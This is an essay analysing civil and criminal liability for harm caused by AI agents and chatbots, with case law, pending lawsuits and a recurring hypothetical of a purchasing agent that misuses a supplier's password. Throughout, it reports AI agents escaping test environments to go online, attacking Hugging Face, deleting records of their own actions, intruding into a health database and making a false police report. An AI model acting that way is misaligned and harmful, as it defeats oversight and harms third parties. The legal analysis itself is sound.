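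Two years later the House of Lords applied this to an accident in Edinburgh. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody would have predicted an explosion, but anyone could have predicted that a lamp might burn a child, and that was enough for liability.

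The rule matters a great deal for AI because a capable agent will often use methods that its makers did not think of, which is much of its value. If a claimant had to show that the developer foresaw the exact method, developers of more inventive systems would be better protected from lawsuits.

Courts still have to decide what counts as a kind of harm, and they do so inconsistently. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal found for the employer because the eruption was not foreseeable, even though a splash was. This is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, where the burn was also foreseeable although the explosion was not.

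If the foreseeable kind of harm is described as broadly as "an AI agent doing something bad", then every harm an agent causes is foreseeable and the negligence test stops protecting careful firms. American lawyers can check for this by comparing the harm with the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard example, an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, so the broken toe falls outside the risk.

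The same check would give different results for some AI incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a suit that four non-profit groups brought against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November 2026, lists unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A company that carelessly lets a hacking agent out of a test environment should expect something like the database intrusion. It could argue more strongly that a false tip about a crime was a different kind of harm, unless it had seen its models make things up and contact outsiders before.

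The olive oil supplier could therefore probably rely on the broader description of the purchasing agent's conduct, as misuse of access to another firm's computer. The incidents in the non-profits' complaint would make such misuse easier to foresee, but only for harms that happen after the incidents became public, because a court judges foreseeability by what a reasonable firm would have known at the time.

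### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reported that Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". The state argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards during testing, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

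OpenAI's own report gives the state some of its best evidence. According to Axios, an internal team noticed around late May that agents were going online when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The company later wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

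This is strong evidence of foreseeability, since by then OpenAI had seen its agents do part of what they did in July. It is weaker evidence of factual causation, because an earlier response might not have prevented the attack. If staff had paused one test and restarted it with small changes, for example, the agents might still have reached Hugging Face. A claimant seeking compensation would have to prove what a reasonable response in June would have been and that it would have prevented the attack.

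California's task is easier because it is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face. It claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. It also claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its testing. A public prosecutor can win under that law without proving that anyone lost money. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants an injunction (an order to stop the harm), disgorgement (giving up profits made through the wrongdoing) and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to only $200,000, but the total could be enormous if each misled customer counts.

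Courts disagree about how far public nuisance reaches. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, even though many builders, painters and owners had made their own decisions in between. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. OpenAI would find it hard to use that reasoning because it was the developer, deployer and user of the agents, which it was running for its own tests with no customer giving instructions.

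*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response on the day of the lawsuit. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. If the whole industry knew about the problem, that would tend to support the state's argument that the harm was foreseeable. Showing that other labs were no more careful would not be a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, because an entire industry can be slow to take a sensible precaution. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed their similar incidents only after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI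 can argue that the industry understood the danger much less well in early July.

AB 316 might not apply as clearly as Bonta's remarks suggest. The statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, and OpenAI could argue that the state is suing to protect the public and was not itself harmed. OpenAI may not need this argument, because its better defences concern what it knew and how quickly it responded. The lawsuit is separate from any prosecution, since the computer-crime statute requires intent. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's answer was not yet due in early December 2026.

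### When the victim's own act comes last

Some claims against chatbot companies concern the victim's suicide, which judges traditionally treated as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, with exceptions. English law has moved a long way from this. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (2000), the police were liable when a prisoner they knew to be a suicide risk killed himself, although he was of sound mind, because the purpose of their duty was to prevent it. The House of Lords halved the damages to reflect his own part in his death. Californian law has made claims based on carelessness harder for claimants. In *Tate v Canonica* (1960), an appeal court held that a careless defendant is liable for a suicide only if the carelessness left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress may be liable even if the person could have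 controlled it.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first prominent American test involving a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

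The ruling was a significant win for Garcia, but it did not decide causation. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so a jury would still have had to decide whether the app caused the death. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided that question.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the causation issue more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The lawsuit quickly drew official attention, and The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reported that the two states'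 attorneys general had met the company's lawyers and written to it about children's safety.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied causing the death and blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms, along with risk factors that it said came before he used the product. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents can reply that a 16-year-old in crisis is a poor example of someone making a free and informed choice, and that misuse by teenagers is foreseeable if the company's own systems are flagging it. The 377 flagged messages matter most here because they bear on what the company could have known about Adam in particular.

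The factual test may be harder for them because they have to show that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently, and the defence can point to other events in his life. In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. That might help with the Californian rule on suicide, though wanting to keep users engaged is not the same as wanting to distress them. No jury had heard the case by the end of 2025. Much larger litigation has since involved similar allegations. Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI by November 2026 over harm to children and adults who used ChatGPT.

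When a chatbot user harms someone else, the person who acts is neither the victim nor the company, as in the murder-suicide claim mentioned in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Because a mass shooting is a highly deliberate act, the province's best argument would be that OpenAI had a duty to act on what it knew, as in *Dorset Yacht*. This is harder to argue here because the officers in that case had custody of the boys, while OpenAI had no custody of its user.

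### Several causes at once

A court can find that a harm had more than one cause. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

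In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. He had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

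| Award | Amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67% share of the compensation came to $86.43 million. He had already settled with the claimants, and Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla did not have to cover his. Punitive damages punish the defendant for its own conduct, so the jury's division of fault did not reduce them. Tesla said that a pre-trial agreement limited them to three times its own share of the compensation, which would bring its total to about $170 million. The claimants said that the limit was three times the full $129 million, which would leave the punitive award unchanged. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict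 or order a new trial.

The verdict shows that a human mistake can be the larger cause of an accident without breaking the chain of causation. Driver distraction is one of the most predictable risks of a system that does some of the driving. The verdict is less useful as a guide to autonomous agents, because McGee was a person who could bear 67% of the fault, and the Hugging Face attack had no equivalent driver.

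How much the olive oil supplier collects could depend on the rules for sharing fault. Suppose a jury puts 30% of the fault on the supplier, 50% on the wholesaler and 20% on the developer, and the wholesaler then goes bankrupt. In Florida, the supplier could collect only the developer's 20%, or $40,000. In California, each defendant is generally liable for all of a claimant's financial loss, minus the claimant's own share of the fault, so the supplier could collect $140,000 from the developer. The result would usually be the same under English law.

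One of the UK taskforce's examples of a careless victim is a driver who takes a route an AI suggested, knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks a court would probably reduce the driver's damages.

The taskforce also considers harms with several causes, none of which passes the "but for" test by itself. Suppose a hospital tool raises an alarm when a patient's risk score reaches 50. The patient's true score is 57, but three firms have each made a careless error that takes off 4 points, so the tool shows 45 and nobody treats the patient. Each firm can say the alarm would have failed even without its error, because the score would have been 49. Each can also say its error alone would have been harmless, because the score would have been 53. Under the "but for" test, the patient would lose against all three.

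Under English law's principle of material contribution to damage, a claimant in such a case may succeed by showing that a defendant's breach of duty probably contributed materially to the harm, even if the breach was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. Courts already use this principle in some claims over industrial disease and medical negligence, and the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" not to use it for AI. The principle could matter a great deal for systems that several firms build together. The patient would still have to prove that each firm had been careless, and would need enough access to the software to find all three errors.

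## Civil liability that does not depend on anyone's state of mind

A claimant in a civil case about an accident usually does not have to prove what anyone was thinking. Negligence depends on how carefully the defendant behaved, and strict liability can apply even if the defendant was careful. Both suit AI, because the people who build and use AI systems rarely intend the harm that follows, and it would be very hard to prove that the system itself intended it.

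### How much care is reasonable?

The best-known method of deciding whether someone was careless comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge full of flour broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand held its owner partly responsible. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

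In the olive oil case, suppose the wholesaler could have paid $5,000 for a safeguard that blocks any change to another firm's system until a person approves it. If the chance of a $200,000 loss is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $200, and the wholesaler is not careless for going without the safeguard. It is careless if the chance is above 1 in 40, because the expected loss then exceeds the safeguard's $5,000 price. At 1 in 20, for example, the expected loss is $10,000.

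When the chance is 1 in 1,000, the supplier bears the loss. It may get the proper price for the wholesaler's own order, but it is still $160,000 out of pocket. Hand's formula gives a good reason not to spend $5,000 to remove a $200 risk, but it doesn't explain why the supplier should pay when the risk materialises, rather than the wholesaler, who benefits from the agent.

The answer also depends on how many orders the safeguard covers. If the 1 in 1,000 is the risk from a single order, and the wholesaler places 50 orders during the life of the safeguard, the expected loss is $10,000 and the wholesaler should buy the safeguard after all. A safeguard that stops only half the incidents is worth half as much.

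The calculation can come out differently for the developer. Suppose 10,000 businesses use its model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200,000 loss in a year. That is about ten incidents and $2 million of losses. If the developer could halve the risk by spending $500,000 on better training, it would prevent $1 million of losses and should spend the money, even though none of its customers should buy the $5,000 safeguard.

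Courts seldom have figures like these, and English judges weigh the same things without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground, and the House of Lords held that the club was not liable because batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in some 30 years. AI developers can measure some probabilities by running a system thousands of times before release. But these probabilities can change with every new version of the model, and the wholesaler may never see them.

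Even if the supplier proves carelessness, courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. The olive oil left the warehouse undamaged but sold for too little. The supplier could argue that the agent damaged its records, but pure economic loss may still be the wholesaler's best defence. A claim for interfering with the supplier's computer might avoid the problem, but such claims normally require intent.

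### When software is a defective product

Under product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product, however much care it took. American courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia*, where the court accepted that a chatbot app could be a product. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

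European legislators have already made that choice. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It originally covered only products placed on the market "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither set of rules. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by changing the 9 to an 8. AI systems already on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules. Great Britain also keeps those rules for now, through its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on them.

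The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here as it stood shortly before adoption, treats software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The rules exclude free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

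Information is not a product, which could matter a great deal for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product although it had printed advice in its health column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The maker of a chatbot that gave the same advice would argue that this was information too. The injured person would answer that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, is software, and that software which generates dangerous instructions has malfunctioned. The injured person's argument seems better, because the new directive's recitals exclude the content of digital files such as e-books, while a chatbot composes its answer as it runs. But no court has yet ruled on the question under that directive.

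The manufacturer is usually the first defendant. Since the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, the wholesaler in the olive oil case would be the manufacturer of its purchasing agent. The model's developer, as the maker of a component, would also be liable if a fault in the model made the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or another representative inside it. No contract can take away the injured person's rights, although firms can agree among themselves who will ultimately bear the cost.

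### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its interaction with other products, and any ability to keep learning after release. No one has to prove carelessness, but a judge still has to decide how safe an AI system should be. That may involve weighing risks and precautions much as under Hand's formula.

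The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because the evidence is usually in the defendant's hands, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order its disclosure. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
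- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with such a defect. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

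The complexity rule may help claimants less than it appears to. Irish civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant there who can show that a defect is "likely" has nearly won. The rule should make more difference in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of the facts. The disclosure rule could matter more than the complexity rule in both countries, since a developer that loses its test records or keeps them secret would start the case at a disadvantage.

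AI developers are most likely to use the development risks defence, under which a firm is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. A firm cannot escape liability by showing that nobody there had noticed the defect, or that looking for it would have been expensive. If an agent alters prices in 80 of every 1,000 runs, a tester who ran it 50 times would have a 98% chance of seeing this at least once, so the defence would fail. The defence is more plausible for behaviour that appears only in rare conditions that no researcher knew to look for.

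The defence can also cover the period after release while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that still runs its model from its own servers could therefore have difficulty relying on what researchers knew at launch. It also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later, if the cause was an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control.

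Member states may keep existing national laws that remove the development-risk defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also remove it for particular categories of product, but only in the public interest and after a waiting period while the Commission considers the proposal.

### What damage counts

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so it would not help the olive oil supplier. A parent whose home AI agent deletes the only copies of the family's photographs is in a much better position to claim.

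| Harm caused by a defective AI system | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used for both home and work | Yes |
| Damage to a machine used only for work | No |
| Loss of private photographs | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Loss of files used partly for work | No |
| Money an agent wastes on the wrong flights | No, unless it follows from damage that is covered |
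| Discrimination or a breach of privacy, by itself | No |

Even the parent with the lost photographs would have no material loss if a free back-up existed. Many of the mistakes that an AI agent makes in an office would cost money without breaking anything, and the table shows that these rules do not cover such losses. For those, the claimant needs a contract, a negligence claim or some other national rule.

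The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped with some of those claims. It would have left national fault rules in place but given claimants, including companies, easier access to evidence and a presumption about causation. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes. The Polish government, which then chaired the Council, had wanted to keep working on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. A company that loses money to someone else's AI agent therefore still has to use the ordinary law of the relevant member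 state.

### Treating the machine like an employee

If the supplier could use the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts, it would not need to show that the wholesaler was careless.

The rule that employers are liable for their employees' torts does not strictly fit a machine, because a tort is a breach of a legal duty and software owes none. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, raises this objection against scholars who want to extend the rule. One could ask whether the act would have been a tort if a human had done it, but the paper warns that mapping AI actions onto human ones can hide important differences. For example, an AI agent can work through thousands of suppliers' websites in a night, and the standard of care for a human buyer gives no guidance on doing that safely. The paper proposes giving AI agents legal duties, and whether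 to do so is a question about legal status.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for extending the rule anyway. She starts from the "judgment-proof" agent, a person who does harm while acting for someone else and cannot pay for it. The victim recovers from the principal instead of the agent. An AI system is always judgment-proof. Lior examines rival analogies, with products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons", and concludes that each involves the same three parties: someone in control, the thing they control, and a victim. The person in control can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can usually do nothing.

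The argument about control is persuasive, but it leaves open who the principal is, and Lior acknowledges that there may be several. The wholesaler looks like the employer because it gave the purchasing agent its job. The developer shaped how the agent does any job, an influence few employers have over their staff. Liability would give the wholesaler a reason to supervise the agent, but the wholesaler could not retrain the model.

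The wholesaler could still argue that changing the price list was not part of the job. In the United States, an employee generally acts outside the scope of employment by following an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. In England, the UK Supreme Court held in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) that a supermarket was not liable for the actions of an employee who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of a grudge. The purchasing agent, by contrast, changed the list to get the wholesaler a low price, so if a court treated it as an employee, the scope rule would probably favour the supplier.

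### Tigers, explosives and powerful models

The law already holds people liable for harm done by animals, which have no legal duties and whose intentions do not matter. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls a visitor. Under the traditional common law rule, a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if they knew the dog was dangerous. England's Animals Act 1971 makes a similar distinction, although judges have interpreted it broadly. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses bolted from a field in panic and hit a car, and the House of Lords held their keepers liable even though they had not been careless.

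The comparison with dogs suggests a rule that would become stricter as evidence of danger accumulated. A firm that had seen its agents break into other systems would pay for the next break-in, whatever precautions it took. But the law of animals makes the keeper liable, and rarely the breeder. If the wholesaler is the keeper, the developer is not liable. The developer might instead count as the keeper, because it runs the model on its own machines and can alter it at any time, but then it could be liable for what thousands of customers ask the model to do.

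American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In general, the activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Ordinary chatbots would be too common to qualify, now that more than a billion people use AI. Testing a highly capable hacking agent might be uncommon enough, since only a few companies do this, but the harm would often be financial or digital rather than physical.

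A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with risks from advanced technology, would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable when those systems cause catastrophic harm. The institute argues mainly that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories control the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model. The first argument is weaker in the EU, where courts can order disclosure and presume a defect. Any liability rule would also be limited in a catastrophe, because the losses could exceed everything the developer owns.

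Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, makes a broader case for strict liability, arguing that it would move risk from society to the companies that expect to earn vast revenues from AI. In the olive oil case, at a risk of 1 in 1,000, a strictly liable wholesaler would still not buy the $5,000 safeguard, since paying for the occasional loss is cheaper. But it would have to count the $200 of expected loss as a cost of each order. If the agent saved only $150 an order compared with a human buyer who poses no such risk, the wholesaler would go back to the human buyer. Under a negligence rule, the wholesaler would keep the agent because somebody else would bear the $200 expected loss.

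Pearson (2026), in a student article for the *Arizona State Law Journal*, instead proposes shielding end users from negligence liability. He argues that AI models are too complex, changeable and unpredictable for the existing rules to work well. The shield is easier to accept for the wholesaler's employee, who typed one ordinary instruction, than for the wholesaler, if it also counts as an end user, because the wholesaler decided what the agent could reach and whether anyone would watch it.

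### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Some civil claims do depend on a state of mind, and AI could accidentally make companies immune to them. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model invents a criminal record for a senator, the company could escape liability because nobody there knew about the statement.

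In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should judge AI programs by objective standards, because the programs act on people's behalf and create risks but lack intentions in the human sense. Courts could, for instance, presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or apply a duty of reasonable care or strict liability. The people and companies behind the program would answer for a failure, in keeping with the human-causation principle.

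For defamation, they think an AI program should be compared to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. The actual malice rule exists so that people will not be afraid to discuss public issues, and a program cannot be afraid. Treating defamation as a design problem would give companies a reason to install filters, for example. For copyright, they suggest that a company should be able to rely on fair use, the American defence that permits some copying, if it has taken a set of reasonable steps to reduce infringement. Courts would then not have to compare each output with each original.

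The proposal has several weaknesses:

- **A company can be afraid even if its program cannot.** A developer facing thousands of defamation claims might block its model from discussing politicians at all, and the public would lose accurate answers along with false ones. The intellectual property firm Grünecker has the same worry about the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews.
- **Reasonable care does not help every victim.** Under the copyright proposal, an author whose novel a model reproduces might get nothing if the company had good filters.
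- **It is unclear whose conduct the court should judge.** If it is the company's design and testing, the proposal adds little to ordinary negligence. If it is the agent's own act, the court needs an idea of what a reasonable AI agent would do, and no such standard exists yet.

A more basic objection is that AI agents may now have something like intentions. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to delete records of what they had done, which in a person would be strong evidence of a guilty purpose. Ayres and Balkin claim only that AI agents "currently" lack intentions, and their proposal would work even if that were false. An objective standard spares the court from deciding whether a machine has a mind, which is useful when experts disagree about it.

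The olive oil supplier would benefit most if a court applied the presumption to the agent itself. The agent used a password without permission and cut a price, and the foreseeable consequence was that the supplier would sell its oil too cheaply. A claim that requires intentional interference might then succeed against the wholesaler, although nobody there intended to interfere. That would greatly extend liability, and a judge might well prefer to leave the change to legislators.

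### The CLAIM Act

The Trump administration favours lawsuits over new safety rules. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when AI's creators are "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether existing law is strong enough, and that few precedents show how careful developers must be or how they should share responsibility with users. Law professor Gabriel Weil said an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

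US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue, which would include people who never bought or used the system. Bessent's words describe this proposal better than existing law, under which a careful developer often pays nothing.

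A narrower bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Claimants would still have to argue about what was reasonable, whereas the CLAIM Act would remove the need for that argument, at least in claims against the developer.

The CLAIM Act has no legal force. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published it as a "discussion draft", a text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill.

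If it did pass, the olive oil supplier could sue the developer without proving carelessness, provided the final text covered purely financial loss. The developer would object that the wholesaler chose the agent's tools and left it running all weekend, but the developer could recover the cost of such claims through its prices. With 10,000 business customers and ten $200,000 losses a year, it would need to charge each customer about $200 more. Careful customers would pay as much as careless ones, unless the developer charged more to those who gave their agents wide access and little supervision. The wholesaler built the purchasing agent on another firm's model, so it might also count as a developer, depending on how legislators defined the word.

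## Criminal guilt when no human intended the crime

Even if the olive oil supplier recovered its whole $200,000, that would not settle whether anyone had committed a crime. Nobody at the wholesaler or the developer wanted the agent to use the supplier's password. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

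Most serious crimes require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, though criminal negligence is enough for a few. The definitions below follow the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly copied.

| State of mind | Meaning | What it would take in the olive oil case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to do the act or cause the result | The employee tells the agent to break in and cut the price |
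| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow | A manager gives the agent the password, sure that it will use it to change the price |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave | A manager reads that the agent has been trying out stray passwords, and still leaves it running all weekend |
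| Criminal negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care | Nobody asks what the agent might do online, though any competent firm would |

English courts use a similar scale, but with intention instead of purpose. A jury may find that someone intended a result they foresaw as virtually certain.

Criminal negligence requires much worse carelessness than a claim for compensation does. Under Learned Hand's formula, the wholesaler was careless to skip the $5,000 safeguard if the chance of a $200,000 loss was 1 in 30. Few prosecutors would call that a gross departure from reasonable care.

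The employee is the easiest to clear. Her purpose was to buy cheap oil. She had no idea that the agent would find a password, so she neither knew about the break-in nor consciously risked it. Giving one ordinary instruction is not gross negligence either.

The wholesaler is a company, so a court has to look for its state of mind in its people. Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). If no employee is guilty, the company normally isn't either. However, in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court let a jury add together what different employees knew. That could help a prosecutor if one person at the wholesaler knew the agent had access to other firms'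 websites and another knew it had tried stray passwords. But somebody has to decide to run a risk, and combining what different employees knew does not easily show that anyone did. English courts traditionally look for a guilty mind among a company's most senior people, and since 2023 they have been able to consider a wider group of senior managers for fraud and other economic crimes.

The developer has statistics that the other two lack. Suppose again that 10,000 businesses use its model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-in each year. The chance that none of them has a break-in is about 1 in 22,000, so the developer is practically certain that one will happen somewhere. Even so, a court would probably not treat this as knowledge. A firm that builds skyscrapers is also nearly certain that someone will eventually die on one of its sites, but prosecutors don't charge it with knowingly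 killing them.

Recklessness fits the developer better because it concerns risk. If managers had read the figures and refused to spend $500,000 on training that would halve the number of break-ins, a prosecutor could argue that they consciously took an unjustifiable risk. They would reply that 1 in 1,000 is not a substantial risk and that the model's benefits outweigh it. I doubt many juries would convict on those facts, and the prosecutor could make this argument only if recklessness is enough for the offence.

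### Innocent agents

A person who uses an innocent agent, meaning someone not criminally responsible, to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had acted alone. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and put it aside, but the nurse's five-year-old son then gave the baby a fatal dose. The boy was an innocent agent, and the mother was guilty of murder even though her plan did not work as she expected.

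Anyone who deliberately uses an AI to commit a crime is in the same position as the mother. If the employee had told the purchasing agent to break into the supplier's system, she would be guilty of the break-in, even if she had no idea how the agent would do it. An AI system is not a person, so strictly it is closer to a tool than to the five-year-old, but this makes little difference. The US federal version of the rule covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves, and it does not require that the act be done by a person.

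The doctrine fails when the employee asks only for a low price, because it can treat the agent's act as hers but cannot establish that she had a guilty mind. In *Michael* the mother wanted to kill, but in the olive oil case nobody wanted a break-in.

Cases are harder when a person intends one crime and the agent goes further. Suppose the employee tells the agent to copy the supplier's confidential price list, and the agent also changes the prices. She is guilty of the unauthorised copying. Some American courts would hold her responsible for the change too, if it was a natural and probable consequence of the crime she intended. The UK Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for accomplices in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foreseeing that a partner may commit a further crime is evidence of intending to help with it, but the intention itself must now be proved.

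An AI agent can also recruit people who do not know they are helping to commit a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. One agent advertised for someone to hand its user a Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. A similar advertisement could ask a courier to collect a stolen parcel. A courier who did not suspect the parcel was stolen would be innocent, and the AI has no guilty mind that the law recognises. If the user gave the agent a lawful goal, or is anonymous, a court may have nobody to convict.

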